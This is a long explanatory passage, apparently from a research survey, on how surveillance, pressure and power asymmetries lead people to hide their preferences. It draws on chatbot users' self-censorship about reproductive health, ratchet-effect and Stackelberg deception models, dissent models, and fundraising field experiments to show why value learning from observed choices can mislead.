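Most participants were comfortable asking a chatbot about periods or menopause, but 12 were more cautious about abortion. Five people in states where abortion was legal had asked a chatbot about it or said they would, compared with only two in states that banned it. In the states with bans, six people cited legal risk as their main reason for not asking. One participant had wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage, which is not a crime, but decided against it because she did not want to share that information.

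Participants also had reasons to say more. They described chatbots as compassionate and nonjudgmental, and some noticed that a chatbot's follow-up questions drew out details they had not planned to give. Many wanted advice specific to their own bodies, which required describing them. Kaleva and colleagues cite an earlier study in which humanlike conversation led people to disclose more, and another in which people discussing their mental health wrongly assumed that US medical privacy law protected them. Greater disclosure may therefore reflect both greater trust and a mistaken belief about m, the chance that someone else will see the conversation.

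The study cannot show whether chatbots increase or reduce openness overall. It included only people who had already used one for this purpose, so it missed those who were too worried to start. The interviewers also relied on what people remembered or chose to tell them. But the evidence suggests that a single correction for "self-censorship" would be wrong, because the same person may describe her symptoms in detail yet ask nothing about abortion.

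A developer that learned only from the chats would see few questions about abortion from Texas and might conclude that Texans had little need for good answers. The feedback would also be misleading. One participant said she kept her questions general and accepted general information in return. If someone like her marks a general answer as helpful, that rating trains the reward model to favor general answers to the question, although she might have preferred a personal one if she had felt safe enough to ask for it.

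### Who can read the chats

Participants were unsure who could see their conversations. Fifteen of the 18 thought that a company would probably keep a copy of a chat even after they deleted it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. The judge was hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI said that the order covered its free and ordinary paid plans but not its enterprise and education plans, and that its duty to keep new chats ended on September 26.

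The same judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Even with the name removed, a conversation that contains a town, an age and an unusual medical history may still reveal who the user is.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff, also in New York, ruled in a criminal fraud case that attorney-client privilege did not protect the defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about the case. The ruling did not concern reproductive health, but it gives users little reason to expect the same confidentiality for what they tell a chatbot as for what they tell a lawyer.

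In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their conversations. It would keep their chats for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they refused. The users who worry most about their chats being kept presumably refuse more often, so their questions are less likely to appear in the training data.

A court could demand a conversation even if the company storing it has promised not to look, so a private mode is a weak baseline for frightened users as long as the company stores anything. Kaleva and colleagues offered their participants stronger protection by using anonymous identifiers, removing identifying details from the transcripts and destroying the recordings after transcription. Under those conditions, a participant told them about the question on miscarriage that she had never typed, which no analysis of Copilot's records could have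 found.

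## Games in which the weaker party hides its preferences

A company that promises not to use a record can change its mind once it has the record. Game theorists describe this kind of power by the order of moves, in which the weaker party makes a choice and the stronger party learns from it, then sets new terms. Power asymmetry in this sense doesn't require a threat, so a shop that adjusts its prices to each customer has it too.

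### The ratchet effect

Suppose a buyer values a monthly service at 12. The seller charges 10 in the first month. If the buyer pays, the price stays at 10 in the second month, but if the buyer refuses, the seller cuts it to 4.

- Buying in both months brings (12 − 10) + (12 − 10) = 4.
- Refusing once and then buying brings 0 + (12 − 4) = 8.

In the additive model, the buyer gains 2 by buying in the first month but loses 6 in the second as a result, a net of −4. The buyer therefore refuses, and a seller who takes the refusal at face value wrongly infers that the service is worth less than 10 to the buyer.

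Economists call this kind of concealment the ratchet effect. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trace it to 1980s models in which a worker or firm produces less than it could, because a good result would lead to a more demanding target. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) describes suppliers who hide their true costs from a retailer for fear of worse terms.

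A seller who understands the game can avoid the mistake but still learns little. Under this pricing rule, every buyer who values the service at less than 16 does better by refusing first. If a buyer refuses and then purchases at 4, the seller can therefore infer only that the buyer's value is between 4 and 16. This is pooling again, as with the applicants who clustered at the lender's cutoff.

The seller also earns less. Suppose half the buyers value the service at 12 and half at 5. Under the reactive rule, every buyer refuses the first offer and pays 4 in the second month, so the seller earns 4 per buyer. With a fixed price of 10, half the buyers would pay in both months, and the seller would earn an average of 10 per buyer. The general result, which Albert and colleagues call the No Learning Theorem, is that if a buyer is patient and looks ahead, no policy that reacts to the buyer's choices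 earns more than the best fixed price.

The reactive rule can still be profitable when buyers don't look ahead. If buyers who value the service at 12 paid 10 each month, the seller would average 12 under the rule. A seller may therefore have reason to keep using it until customers understand how it works.

### Credible commitment

Now suppose the seller promises to charge 10 in the second month whatever the buyer does in the first. Buying in the first month gains the buyer 2 and does not raise the later price, so the buyer pays, and the seller correctly learns that the buyer values the service at 10 or more. The buyer would make the same first choice at any other second-month price, as long as that price did not depend on the choice.

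The buyer must believe the promise, however, and the seller has a reason to break it. After a refusal, a price of 10 will probably earn nothing, while a price of 4 may earn something. If the buyer thinks there is a chance q that the seller will cut the price, refusing brings 8q + 2(1 − q) on average, and buying brings 4. Refusing is better whenever q is above one third, so the buyer may refuse even when they think the seller will probably keep the promise.

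Commitment also matters for the strategyproof methods described earlier. Designers of such methods often rely on the revelation principle, by which anything they can achieve with one set of rules can also be achieved with rules under which people report honestly. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) points out that the ratchet effect makes this principle fail in many repeated sales. People have little reason to report honestly under the current rules if the learner can change them later.

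*Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) suggests that a seller can make a promise more credible by publishing all its prices in advance, but notes that the seller still needs some way to bind itself to them. *Turning the Ratchet* shows that having several long-term partners can also make a firm's promises more credible, because a firm that breaks its word to one partner may lose the chance to learn from the rest.

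Another solution is to delay the learning. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, imagine a third party that withholds each choice from the learner for D rounds. Suppose that a person can gain at most 1 in any round, and values each round at a fraction γ of the one before. A choice made today cannot affect the person's terms until D rounds have passed, so the most they can gain by misleading the learner is

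γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

Nobody would give up more than this amount today to mislead the learner. To keep the amount below 0.1, the third party must wait 5 rounds if γ is 0.5, 44 rounds if γ is 0.9, and 688 rounds if γ is 0.99.

Haghtalab and colleagues note that γ can reflect a person's uncertainty about whether they will still be dealing with the learner later. It is low for someone who can easily leave and close to 1 for a worker who expects to depend on the same employer for years, so the delay must be longest for the people with the least freedom to leave. A long delay also slows the learning. The formula limits gains to 1 per round, but if a person fears a penalty a hundred times larger, the possible gain from hiding grows by the same factor.

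A learner that commits to a plan can sometimes still use what it learns. Albert and colleagues studied games with random payoffs in which the stronger party commits to a complete plan, including how it will react to each choice. They proved that as the number of possible types of weaker party grows, the probability that learning raises the stronger party's payoff approaches 1, even when the weaker party is fully strategic. Pricing is an exception. However, the stronger party's payoff can rise even if it has a poor estimate of what the weaker party wants.

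### How much dissent people express

A buyer can hide a preference by saying no, but people who disagree with a government can choose how much of their disagreement to show. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) model this choice in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*. Each person has a level of desired dissent δ between 0 and 1, and chooses how much to express, a, which is at most δ. The authority has three settings: its surveillance ν, its tolerance τ and the severity of its punishment ψ. It notices an act with probability

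ν + (1 − ν)·a

so that stronger dissent is easier to notice. It punishes only acts that it notices and that exceed its tolerance. The person chooses a to maximize the expected value of

β·(1 − δ + a) − punishment

where β is the person's boldness, meaning how much they care about acting as they wish compared with avoiding punishment.

The punishment can be uniform, which means that every offense costs ψ, or proportional, which means that it costs ψ·(a − τ). Suppose that surveillance is 0.2, tolerance is 0.2 and everyone's boldness is 2. With a severity of 1 for uniform punishment and 2 for proportional punishment, the model gives these results:

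| Desired dissent | Expressed under uniform punishment | Expressed under proportional punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Daymude and colleagues call people compliant if their desired dissent is within the authority's tolerance, self-censoring if they express less dissent than they want to, and defiant if they express it all despite the risk of punishment. Under uniform punishment, people who want to express between 0.2 and 0.5 all stop at 0.2. Those who want to express more than 0.5 are defiant, because the authority punishes small and large offenses equally if it notices them. Under proportional punishment, people with mild dissent express all of it, while those with the strongest dissent stop at 0.6.

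Under uniform punishment, a learner that took expressed dissent at face value would see a contented majority, a group of extremists and nobody in between, and might wrongly conclude that the country was polarized. Under proportional punishment, it would wrongly conclude that nobody was very angry.

Differences in boldness make it harder to infer the preferences of people who express exactly the tolerated level of dissent. Under the same uniform punishment, someone with a boldness of 1.2 never defies the authority, however angry they are. If their desired dissent is 0.9, they still express only 0.2, the same as a bolder person whose desired dissent is 0.3. A learner could not tell these two people apart even if it knew all the authority's settings.

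An authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it, and threatening a penalty so severe that nobody dissents. Everyone then behaves the same way, whatever their preferences. The authority never has to punish anyone, so a learner would find no punishments in the record to suggest that people were afraid.

Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts with moderate settings, changes one of them at random in each round and keeps the change if its total costs don't rise. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first came to allow all dissent, because punishing nearly everyone would have added too much to those costs. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while raising surveillance and severity, and by round 5,000 it had suppressed almost all dissent. In simulations with bolder populations, the authority often kept tolerating dissent.

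They compare the successful crackdown to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, in which the Chinese government invited criticism and later sent thousands of critics to penal camps and labor exile. The simulated people respond only to the current round's rules and don't look ahead. But people who remembered such a campaign would have good reason to stay quiet the next time the government became more tolerant, so that period would be a poor baseline.

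The model also leaves out the influence of other people's silence, which is central to Kuran's theory. Daymude and colleagues illustrate the model with real cases instead of fitting it to data, and the cases don't all agree with other evidence. They cite a study by Wang and Mayer, which found that Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted accounts and old posts and avoided political topics after the national security law, but the survey of Facebook users described earlier found no direct chilling effect of the same law.

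### Followers who imitate other preferences

The people in the dissent model want to avoid punishment, but they don't try to change what the authority believes about them. In some leader-follower games, the weaker party does try to change the stronger party's beliefs. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's preferences can try different strategies and learn from the responses. To mislead the leader, the follower can respond as someone with different preferences would.

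In a simple example from *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack.

| Attacker's behavior while the defender learns | Time the guard spends at A | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
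|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| As if A were worth only 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The even split limits the defender's worst-case loss, so the defender could have chosen it without knowing anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues proved that in security games of this kind, leading the defender to such a strategy is always among the attacker's best deceptions. The defender then gains nothing from trying to learn the attacker's preferences. More data would not expose the deception, because the attacker keeps behaving as if A were worth 1.

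*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends this to all finite leader-follower games. It proves that a follower can imitate suitable preferences to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least as much as the leader could guarantee without knowing anything about the follower. A program can compute these preferences efficiently.

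The payoffs in one of their examples could describe an employer who decides what share x of a worker's shifts will be unpleasant. If the worker stays, the employer gets x and the worker gets 1 − x. If the worker leaves, the employer gets nothing and the worker takes another job worth 0.1. An employer who knows the value of the other job makes 90 percent of the shifts unpleasant, and the worker stays for a payoff of 0.1. If the worker has always behaved as if the other job were worth 0.9, the employer makes only 10 percent of them unpleasant, and the worker gets 0.9.

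Few workers could use the great power this seems to give the weaker party. To keep up the pretense, this worker would have to turn down an offer in which half the shifts are unpleasant, worth 0.5, and take a job worth 0.1. Gan and colleagues leave such losses out of their analysis because they expect the learning period to be short compared with what follows. Someone who needs this month's wages may not be able to wait that long. The follower must also know what the leader wants, or have time to find out. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes a patient follower that explores the leader's payoffs until it finds the best deception.

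A leader can discourage deception by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the guard example, the defender could announce that it will always guard B one percentage point less than its estimates recommend. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally must then attack B, which is now slightly easier, to keep up the pretense. The attacker's payoff is then 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

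Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) study such policies more generally in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. The leader publishes a menu that lists its strategy for each type of follower. They prove that some menu always gives every type a reason to be honest, and that the best such menu is at least as good for the leader as using one strategy for everyone. With many types, though, even finding a menu close to the best is computationally intractable. The leader must also keep to the menu after learning the follower's type, which is the same kind of promise that fixed prices require.

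Deception can also help both sides. In another example from the same paper, two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. The follower would be better off not cooperating whatever the leader did, so a leader who knows this doesn't cooperate, and both lose 2. If the follower behaves as if it enjoyed mutual cooperation, the leader can safely cooperate, and both lose only 1. A leader that judged its learning by its results would never discover that it was wrong about the follower's preferences.

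### Which interactions reveal preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning in games is an attempt to estimate what players want while allowing for how they respond to each other. A player's behavior usually reveals only that player's payoffs averaged over what the other player might do. In the union example, attendance of 27 percent could mean that the worker feared the manager or disliked meetings.

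If the chance of discovery falls from 10 to 5 percent, and the worker knows this, a frightened worker attends 50 percent of the time, while one who dislikes meetings continues to attend 27 percent of the time. A learner that knows both chances of discovery can solve for u and k separately. Comparing watched and unwatched evenings gave only the product m·k.

This intuition underlies Bergerault and colleagues' result that data from one fixed policy may never be enough. Their algorithm chooses each new policy to reduce the leader's uncertainty about the follower's rewards as much as possible. They aim to recover those rewards only well enough for the leader to plan. In simulations of an anti-poaching patrol, the algorithm did about as well as the alternatives or better, but the simulated poachers behaved exactly as it assumed.

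Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how many different policies a researcher needs to see. They study firms that react to a rival in a market with M possible states, where K numbers are enough to describe how a firm's payoff depends on the rival's actions in each state. The minimum number of rival policies is

(M·K − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up

With two states and two such numbers, the researcher needs three policies. With fewer, some payoffs stay hidden even if the researcher also observes markets that change in different ways over time.

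A researcher who sees enough policies can identify the weaker party's preferences, but the estimates may still be useless if the policies are too similar. In the union example, lowering the chance of discovery from 10 to 5 percent changes the frightened worker's log odds by 1, and about 40 evenings under each condition would be enough to detect this. Raising it from 10 to 10.1 percent changes them by only 0.02, which would take about 100,000 evenings under each condition to detect. Liu and Lin prove more generally that if the variation in rivals' behavior is ten times smaller, a researcher needs about a hundred times as much data to measure the effect of one rival, and ten thousand times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals jointly.

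Their data on American Airlines and Southwest show how serious this can be. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 route-quarters they examined, so American seldom faced a route without it. Even the effect of Southwest that was easiest to estimate had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of American's observed behavior. Narrowing the margin to the width of that range would take roughly 35 times as much data. A learner would have the same trouble in a country where surveillance is nearly constant, because it would seldom see how people behave when they aren't watched.

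Further assumptions can make up for missing variation. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recover rewards from games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss and both players choose with some noise. The assumption of opposed interests may fit a poacher and a ranger, but few workers want exactly the opposite of what their employer wants. The learner also can't always check this assumption. Bergerault and colleagues cite a result by Freihaut and Ramponi that behavior sometimes doesn't reveal whether players are competing or cooperating. A system may therefore be unable to tell from behavior alone whether a person treats it as a partner or an opponent.

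Some noise in people's choices helps in inferring their preferences, because the frequency of each choice shows how strongly they prefer it. High stakes reduce this advantage. The guarantee of Bergerault and colleagues applies only after a warm-up period whose length includes a factor of about e^(2S), where S is the largest possible size of the follower's preferences, measured in units of noise. This factor is about 55 when S is 2 and about 485 million when S is 10. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up, but without the guarantee.

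### When a frightened person misjudges the observer

All this work assumes that the follower knows what the leader is doing. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the poacher responds to the actual patrol, and Liu and Lin assume that each firm responds to its rival's actual policy. But a frightened worker responds to their beliefs about the manager, which may be wrong.

Suppose again that the worker's own advantage of attending is +1 and that discovery would cost 20. The learner lowers the true chance of discovery from 10 to 5 percent, assumes that the worker knows both figures, and solves for u:

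| What the worker believes | Attendance at 10% | Attendance at 5% | Learner's estimate of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true chance | 27% | 50% | +1 |
| Twice the true chance | 5% | 27% | +1 |
| The true chance plus 5 points | 12% | 27% | 0 |
| Always 10% | 27% | 27% | −1 |

If the worker overestimates the risk by a constant factor, the estimate of u is still correct, although the learner will think that the worker fears a penalty of 40. The estimate is wrong when the worker would still expect some risk if the true risk were zero. In the last row, the worker hasn't noticed the change or doesn't believe it. The learner ran a proper experiment and found no response, so it concludes that fear doesn't affect the worker's behavior and that the worker dislikes meetings.

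Memory can have a similar effect. *Responding to Promises* (2024) studies followers who don't intend to mislead but consider the leader's past strategies as well as the current one. If the worker believes the chance is 7.5 percent, the average of the old and new chances, attendance rises only to 38 percent, and the learner estimates that u is 0. Keeping the lower chance in place for longer would help if the worker's belief gradually caught up, but not if one past betrayal had permanently destroyed the worker's trust.

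The dissent model allows for such mistakes, since Daymude and colleagues show that their results hold if people act on their own estimates of the authority's settings. But a learner without those estimates can still infer the wrong preferences. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2, but a person with a desired dissent of 0.3 and a boldness of 2 believes the tolerance is only 0.1. Under the uniform punishment in the earlier example, this person expresses 0.1. A learner given the true tolerance would treat this act as sincere because it is well within the rules.

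Another problem is that Bergerault and colleagues assume the learner knows in advance which features of the situation might matter to the follower. For example, a worker might fear that the manager will speak to their landlord, and the learner's set of features may not include this. If that fear is the same whether or not the manager attends, the learner will mistake it for a dislike of meetings.

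To tell whether workers are unafraid or have not changed their belief about the risk of discovery, the learner needs evidence about that belief. Someone independent of the manager could ask workers how likely they think discovery is, before and after the change. If their answers stay at 10 percent, the learner cannot infer from constant attendance whether they are afraid. The learner could also make a change that workers can check for themselves, such as moving the meeting to a place the manager cannot enter.

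## Measuring social pressure in door-to-door fundraising

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) separates the wish to give from the discomfort of refusing someone face to face. It uses the fact that people who dislike being asked for money can leave the doorbell unanswered. Workers who fear a manager have a harder time showing it, because they may not believe that the manager has stopped watching.

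Between April and October 2008, researchers sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some fundraisers collected for La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for an unfamiliar out-of-state center that studies hurricanes. The researchers randomly assigned each household to one of three groups. One group got no warning. A second found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier that gave the hour of the visit. The third got a similar flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and fundraisers skipped any door with a ticked box.

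People who enjoy giving should try to be at home for an announced visit, while people who give only because refusing is unpleasant should try to miss it. The two motives therefore predict different results:

| | If people give from generosity | If people give under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyer: doors opened | More | Fewer | 37%, down from 41% |
| Flyer: households giving | More | Fewer | No clear change |
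| Flyer with box: doors opened | Same as with plain flyer | Fewer still | 32% |
| Flyer with box: households giving | Same as with plain flyer | Fewer still | Down 2 points |
| Gifts by mail or online | Some | None | One household |

Without a flyer, about 7 percent of households gave to the hospital and 5 percent to the hurricane center. The plain flyer may have left giving unchanged because it attracted some willing donors and drove away a similar number of reluctant ones. Between 10 and 12 percent of households ticked the box, which let them avoid the fundraiser with almost no effort. With the box, the share giving $10 or less fell by about half, while the share giving more stayed the same. Social pressure explains this well, since someone who wants to end an awkward conversation usually gives a small sum.

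The evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on door-opening. The 2-point fall in giving has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and for the hospital alone it is not significant. In the raw figures, giving to the hospital was slightly higher with the box, and the fall appeared only when DellaVigna and colleagues compared visits by the same fundraiser on the same day. They had good reason to make that comparison, because the mix of treatments changed over the months and donations dropped during the financial crisis that autumn.

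### From avoidance to a price

To express the discomfort in dollars, the researchers needed to know how strongly people at the door respond to gaining or losing a dollar. They ran a second experiment with 11,900 households, in which visitors asked people to complete a survey and paid them $0, $5 or $10. In 2009, the share of people who opened the door was nearly 6 percentage points higher when a flyer offered $10 for a five-minute survey than when it offered no payment.

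DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that each dollar someone expects to gain or lose changes their chance of opening the door by 4 points, and that only 34 percent of households noticed and remembered the flyer. For people who would refuse to give, the effect of a flyer is then roughly

fall in door opening = share who noticed × response per dollar × cost of refusing

A fall of 5.1 points implies a cost of 0.051 / (0.34 × 0.040) = $3.75, which is the estimate for the hospital. The estimate for the hurricane center is $1.44. The full calculation also uses the amounts people gave, and the difference between the two charities seems to come mainly from those amounts, because the flyer reduced door opening by about 4 points for both.

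The model assumes that giving nothing carries the full cost and that each dollar given, up to $10, removes a tenth of it. For the hospital, each of those dollars therefore brings relief worth 37.5 cents. Someone who values giving the next dollar at 70 cents would keep it if nobody asked, but gives it at the door because the satisfaction and relief together are worth more than a dollar. Someone who cares nothing for the hospital refuses, because the relief alone is worth less than a dollar. By this estimate, about three quarters of households are in that position. Their behavior cannot show whether they are indifferent to the hospital or dislike it, since both groups refuse and avoid the visit.

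Without the pressure, about 75 percent of the hospital's donors would still give something, and the hospital would receive 73 percent as much money. But only 52 percent of donors were glad about the visit, because many of the others gave more than they wanted to. An assistant that used gifts made at the door to decide how much to donate privately for these donors would give the hospital over a third more than they would give without the pressure.

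These figures depend on assumptions that the experiment does not test. The model assumes that everyone has the same cost of refusing, that people correctly predict how they will react at the door, and that they find it as hard to stay away as to arrange to be home. Relaxing the last assumption changed the estimates little. Changing the assumed distribution of generosity across the population mattered more, with other plausible distributions giving estimates from $2.42 to $5.00 for the cost of refusing the hospital.

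The share of reluctant donors is also less certain than it looks. If only a third of households noticed the flyer, a 2-point fall in giving overall means a fall of nearly 6 points among those who did. About 7 percent of households normally gave, so this would mean that four in five donors were reluctant. The model's estimate is lower, at about half, because it also has to fit the rest of the data. Both figures are within the margin of error.

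### Other reasons to avoid a fundraiser

Some people may want to give but dislike talking to strangers. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that these people could have mailed a check after reading the flyer, and only one household gave by mail or online. This counts against the explanation, but few people would bother to mail $5, and some may enjoy giving only in person.

*Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) offers a kinder explanation of why people avoid fundraisers. The researchers placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston. When the ringers stayed silent, hardly anyone avoided them. When the ringers said "please give today", donations rose by 45 to 69 percent, but nearly a third of the shoppers who would have passed a lone ringer used another entrance. Andreoni and colleagues compare these shoppers to people who love cake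 and stay away from the bakery. In their account, the shoppers feel real sympathy, but they know that a request will arouse it and that they can't give every time.

The experiment recorded 17,622 passings but only 16 blocks of time, and Andreoni and colleagues accept that social pressure could also explain the results. On that account, people who give when asked do so to escape an unpleasant moment, whereas on the other they give out of a sympathy they had planned to limit. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that they measure what people want when they read the flyer. If those wishes change in front of the fundraiser, somebody must decide which ones an assistant should serve, because evidence of avoidance can't settle that question.

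### Watched and unwatched choices as two frames

The same conflict arises whenever people choose differently for reasons that seem irrelevant to what is good for them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call such a reason an ancillary condition, such as the order of a list or the option already ticked on a form. To decide what counts as ancillary, they suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. If a condition would change with the chooser, it concerns the act of choosing and is ancillary. A car's color would stay the same, so it is part of the option.

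By this test, a fundraiser's disappointed look is an ancillary condition, because it disappears if an assistant declines by email. Losing a job for attending a union meeting is different, because the manager may dismiss the worker no matter who put the meeting in the calendar. An assistant should leave both out of its estimate of what the person wants, but it should take the threat of dismissal into account when it acts, for as long as the manager can carry it out.

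Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule, under which one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If someone donates at the door but declines by email, the rule ranks neither above the other. They would discard one of the conflicting choices if there was evidence that the person had misunderstood the options, for example because of a failure of attention or memory, but pressure alone is not enough. They also give no special authority to choices about which choice to face, such as ticking the box on the flyer. DellaVigna and colleagues get a dollar figure by trusting the person who ticks the box, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not itself justify.

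Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, recover more by assuming more. They call the irrelevant condition a frame and set four requirements:

- What people want does not depend on the frame.
- Which frame a person faces is unrelated to how they would choose, as when chance decides.
- People who would choose the same option in both frames want that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from everyone else.

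Observation can serve as the frame. Suppose that an office invites its staff to a monthly dinner. A random half sign a sheet that the manager reads, and 60 percent accept. The other half reply privately, and 30 percent accept. If observation only ever encourages people to accept, then the 30 percent who accept privately would also accept in front of the manager, and the 40 percent who decline in front of the manager would also decline privately. The remaining 30 percent are switchers. Among people who choose the same way in both conditions, the share who want the dinners is

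0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 43 percent

This works even though each person answered only once and nobody can say who the switchers are. What the office can conclude about the whole staff depends on what it will assume:

| Assumption added to the first three requirements | Share of staff who want the dinners |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 90% |
| Observation never discourages anyone from accepting | 30 to 60% |
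| The same, and switchers want dinners as often as the rest | 43% |
| All private answers are sincere | 30% |

The range in the first row is wide because some people might accept only in private, perhaps to avoid looking like flatterers. In the extreme case, 30 percent accept only in private, another 60 percent accept only in front of the manager, and all of them want the dinners.

The third row is convenient but often wrong. Goldin and Reck studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, and participation rose from 49 to 86 percent. Among the 63 percent of employees whom the default did not sway, 78 percent wanted to enroll. But groups of employees who were harder to sway also tended to want the pension more. After adjusting for age, sex, race and pay, the estimated share of all employees who wanted to enroll was 75 percent. It was 69 percent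 under another plausible assumption, that people follow the default when little is at stake for them. Pressure at work could produce a similar difference if it most sways the people who can least afford to lose their jobs.

The office could learn what some switchers want by changing how easily people are swayed without changing their preferences. Suppose that giving staff a week to answer, instead of asking on the spot, moves acceptance from 30 to 32 percent in private and from 60 to 52 percent in front of the manager. Switchers, who accept in front of the manager but decline in private, fall from 30 to 20 percent of the staff. The 10 percent who stopped switching divide into 2 percent who now accept either way and 8 percent who decline either way, so a fifth of that group wants the dinners. The preferences of the remaining switchers are still unknown.

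Goldin and Reck's third requirement is the most likely to fail when the observer is powerful. If a third of the people who accepted privately did so because they suspected that the manager would see their answers, the method counts them as willing because they would have accepted in both conditions. If the switchers don't want the dinners either, the true share is 20 percent, below the range of 30 to 60 percent that was meant to be cautious.

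The first requirement can fail too. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not inconsistent, because the season changes what the person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes alignment research for treating preferences as independent of context and other people. If some staff enjoy the dinners only when the manager knows they are coming, being observed is part of what they want, and subtracting its effect would misrepresent their preferences.

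### A procedure for value learning

Past choices can be good training data for an AI system. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), AI agents that saw 13 of a person's choices correctly predicted 74 percent of that person's later ones, compared with 71 percent for agents that read the person's written instructions. But if people make both the earlier and the later choices under pressure, a system can predict well while mistaking the pressure for preference. The fundraising experiment suggests a way to check:

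1. Decide at random which choices someone observes, and let people verify which ones these are.
2. Offer a random share of the observed people a way to avoid the question that costs nothing and leaves no record of who used it.
3. Offer small payments for a similar task, to learn how much avoidance a dollar of discomfort causes.
4. Compare whole groups, including the people who left, and report a range wherever the switchers' wishes remain unknown.

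Suppose half of the office staff who must answer in front of the manager can first drop out anonymously, and 48 percent of this group accept instead of 60 percent. Then 12 percent of the staff would accept if asked but would rather not be asked. If nobody who wants the dinners drops out, the estimated share of the whole staff who want them narrows from 30–60 percent to 30–48 percent. An assistant could use this range to decide when to ask someone privately instead of accepting for them.

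Comparisons between groups need to include the people who opt out, because they differ from those who stay. In a laboratory study, *Reluctant donors and their reactions to social information* (2025), participants first decided whether to donate and then how much. Seeing news of a large earlier donation before the first decision made some people opt out, while seeing it afterward made people give more. Data on the people who stayed would show generous donors in both cases, so a learner using only that data would miss those who opted out because of the news.

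An exit can also change how people feel about the request. *It's me again… Ask Avoidance and the Dynamics of Charitable Giving* found that donations did not fall when people had an option to avoid repeated requests. Its model suggests that gratitude for the option led people to give more, which could hide a fall in pressure. If the office staff felt similarly grateful, acceptance might drop only to 55 percent, and the learner would underestimate how many had been reluctant.

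### When there is no real way out

The fundraiser and the neighbors could see a tick in the box on the flyer. DellaVigna and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that people avoided the visit merely to protect their reputation, since ticking the box openly signals unwillingness to give. That argument works because a stranger's opinion has few consequences. If a government added a box for citizens who would rather not discuss the president, ticking it would itself look like dissent.

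Suppose using the exit is as bad for a person as giving the wrong answer. Then nobody gains by leaving, so nobody uses the exit and acceptance stays at 60 percent. A learner would see the same result if people felt no pressure. An unused exit is therefore reassuring only if there is independent evidence that using it is safe.

The payments in the third step have a similar limit. They could measure the discomfort of refusing near Chicago because it was equivalent to a few dollars, about as much as researchers can pay for a survey. Offering $10 to people who feared losing their jobs would reveal little about how strong that fear was, and testing it with real dismissals would be unethical.

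Observers with less at stake may benefit from offering a real exit. In DellaVigna and colleagues' model, an unannounced visit for the hospital cost the average household $1.10 in well-being and raised 24 cents after wages. With the opt-out box, the household's loss fell to 56 cents and the hospital's net gain rose to 29 cents, partly because fundraisers wasted less time on people who did not want to see them. A company that wants accurate information about preferences could benefit in the same way. But an employer who uses the dinners to identify disloyal staff gains nothing from letting staff leave unseen, so an outside body would have to run the exit and keep its records from the employer.

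### Watching people without telling them

Hidden observation seems to avoid having to persuade people that nobody is watching, because they can't adjust their behavior for researchers they haven't noticed. At the supermarket near Boston, the bell ringers counted donors with a device in an apron pocket, and assistants counted shoppers from parked cars. An ethics board approved the study.

Residents who don't know they are being studied could still adjust their behavior for the fundraiser at the door. Hiding the learner removes only the learner's own influence. If an AI system secretly recorded who attended a union meeting, it would still find that frightened workers stayed home. Its records would provide an unwatched baseline only if no one else with power over the workers was watching.

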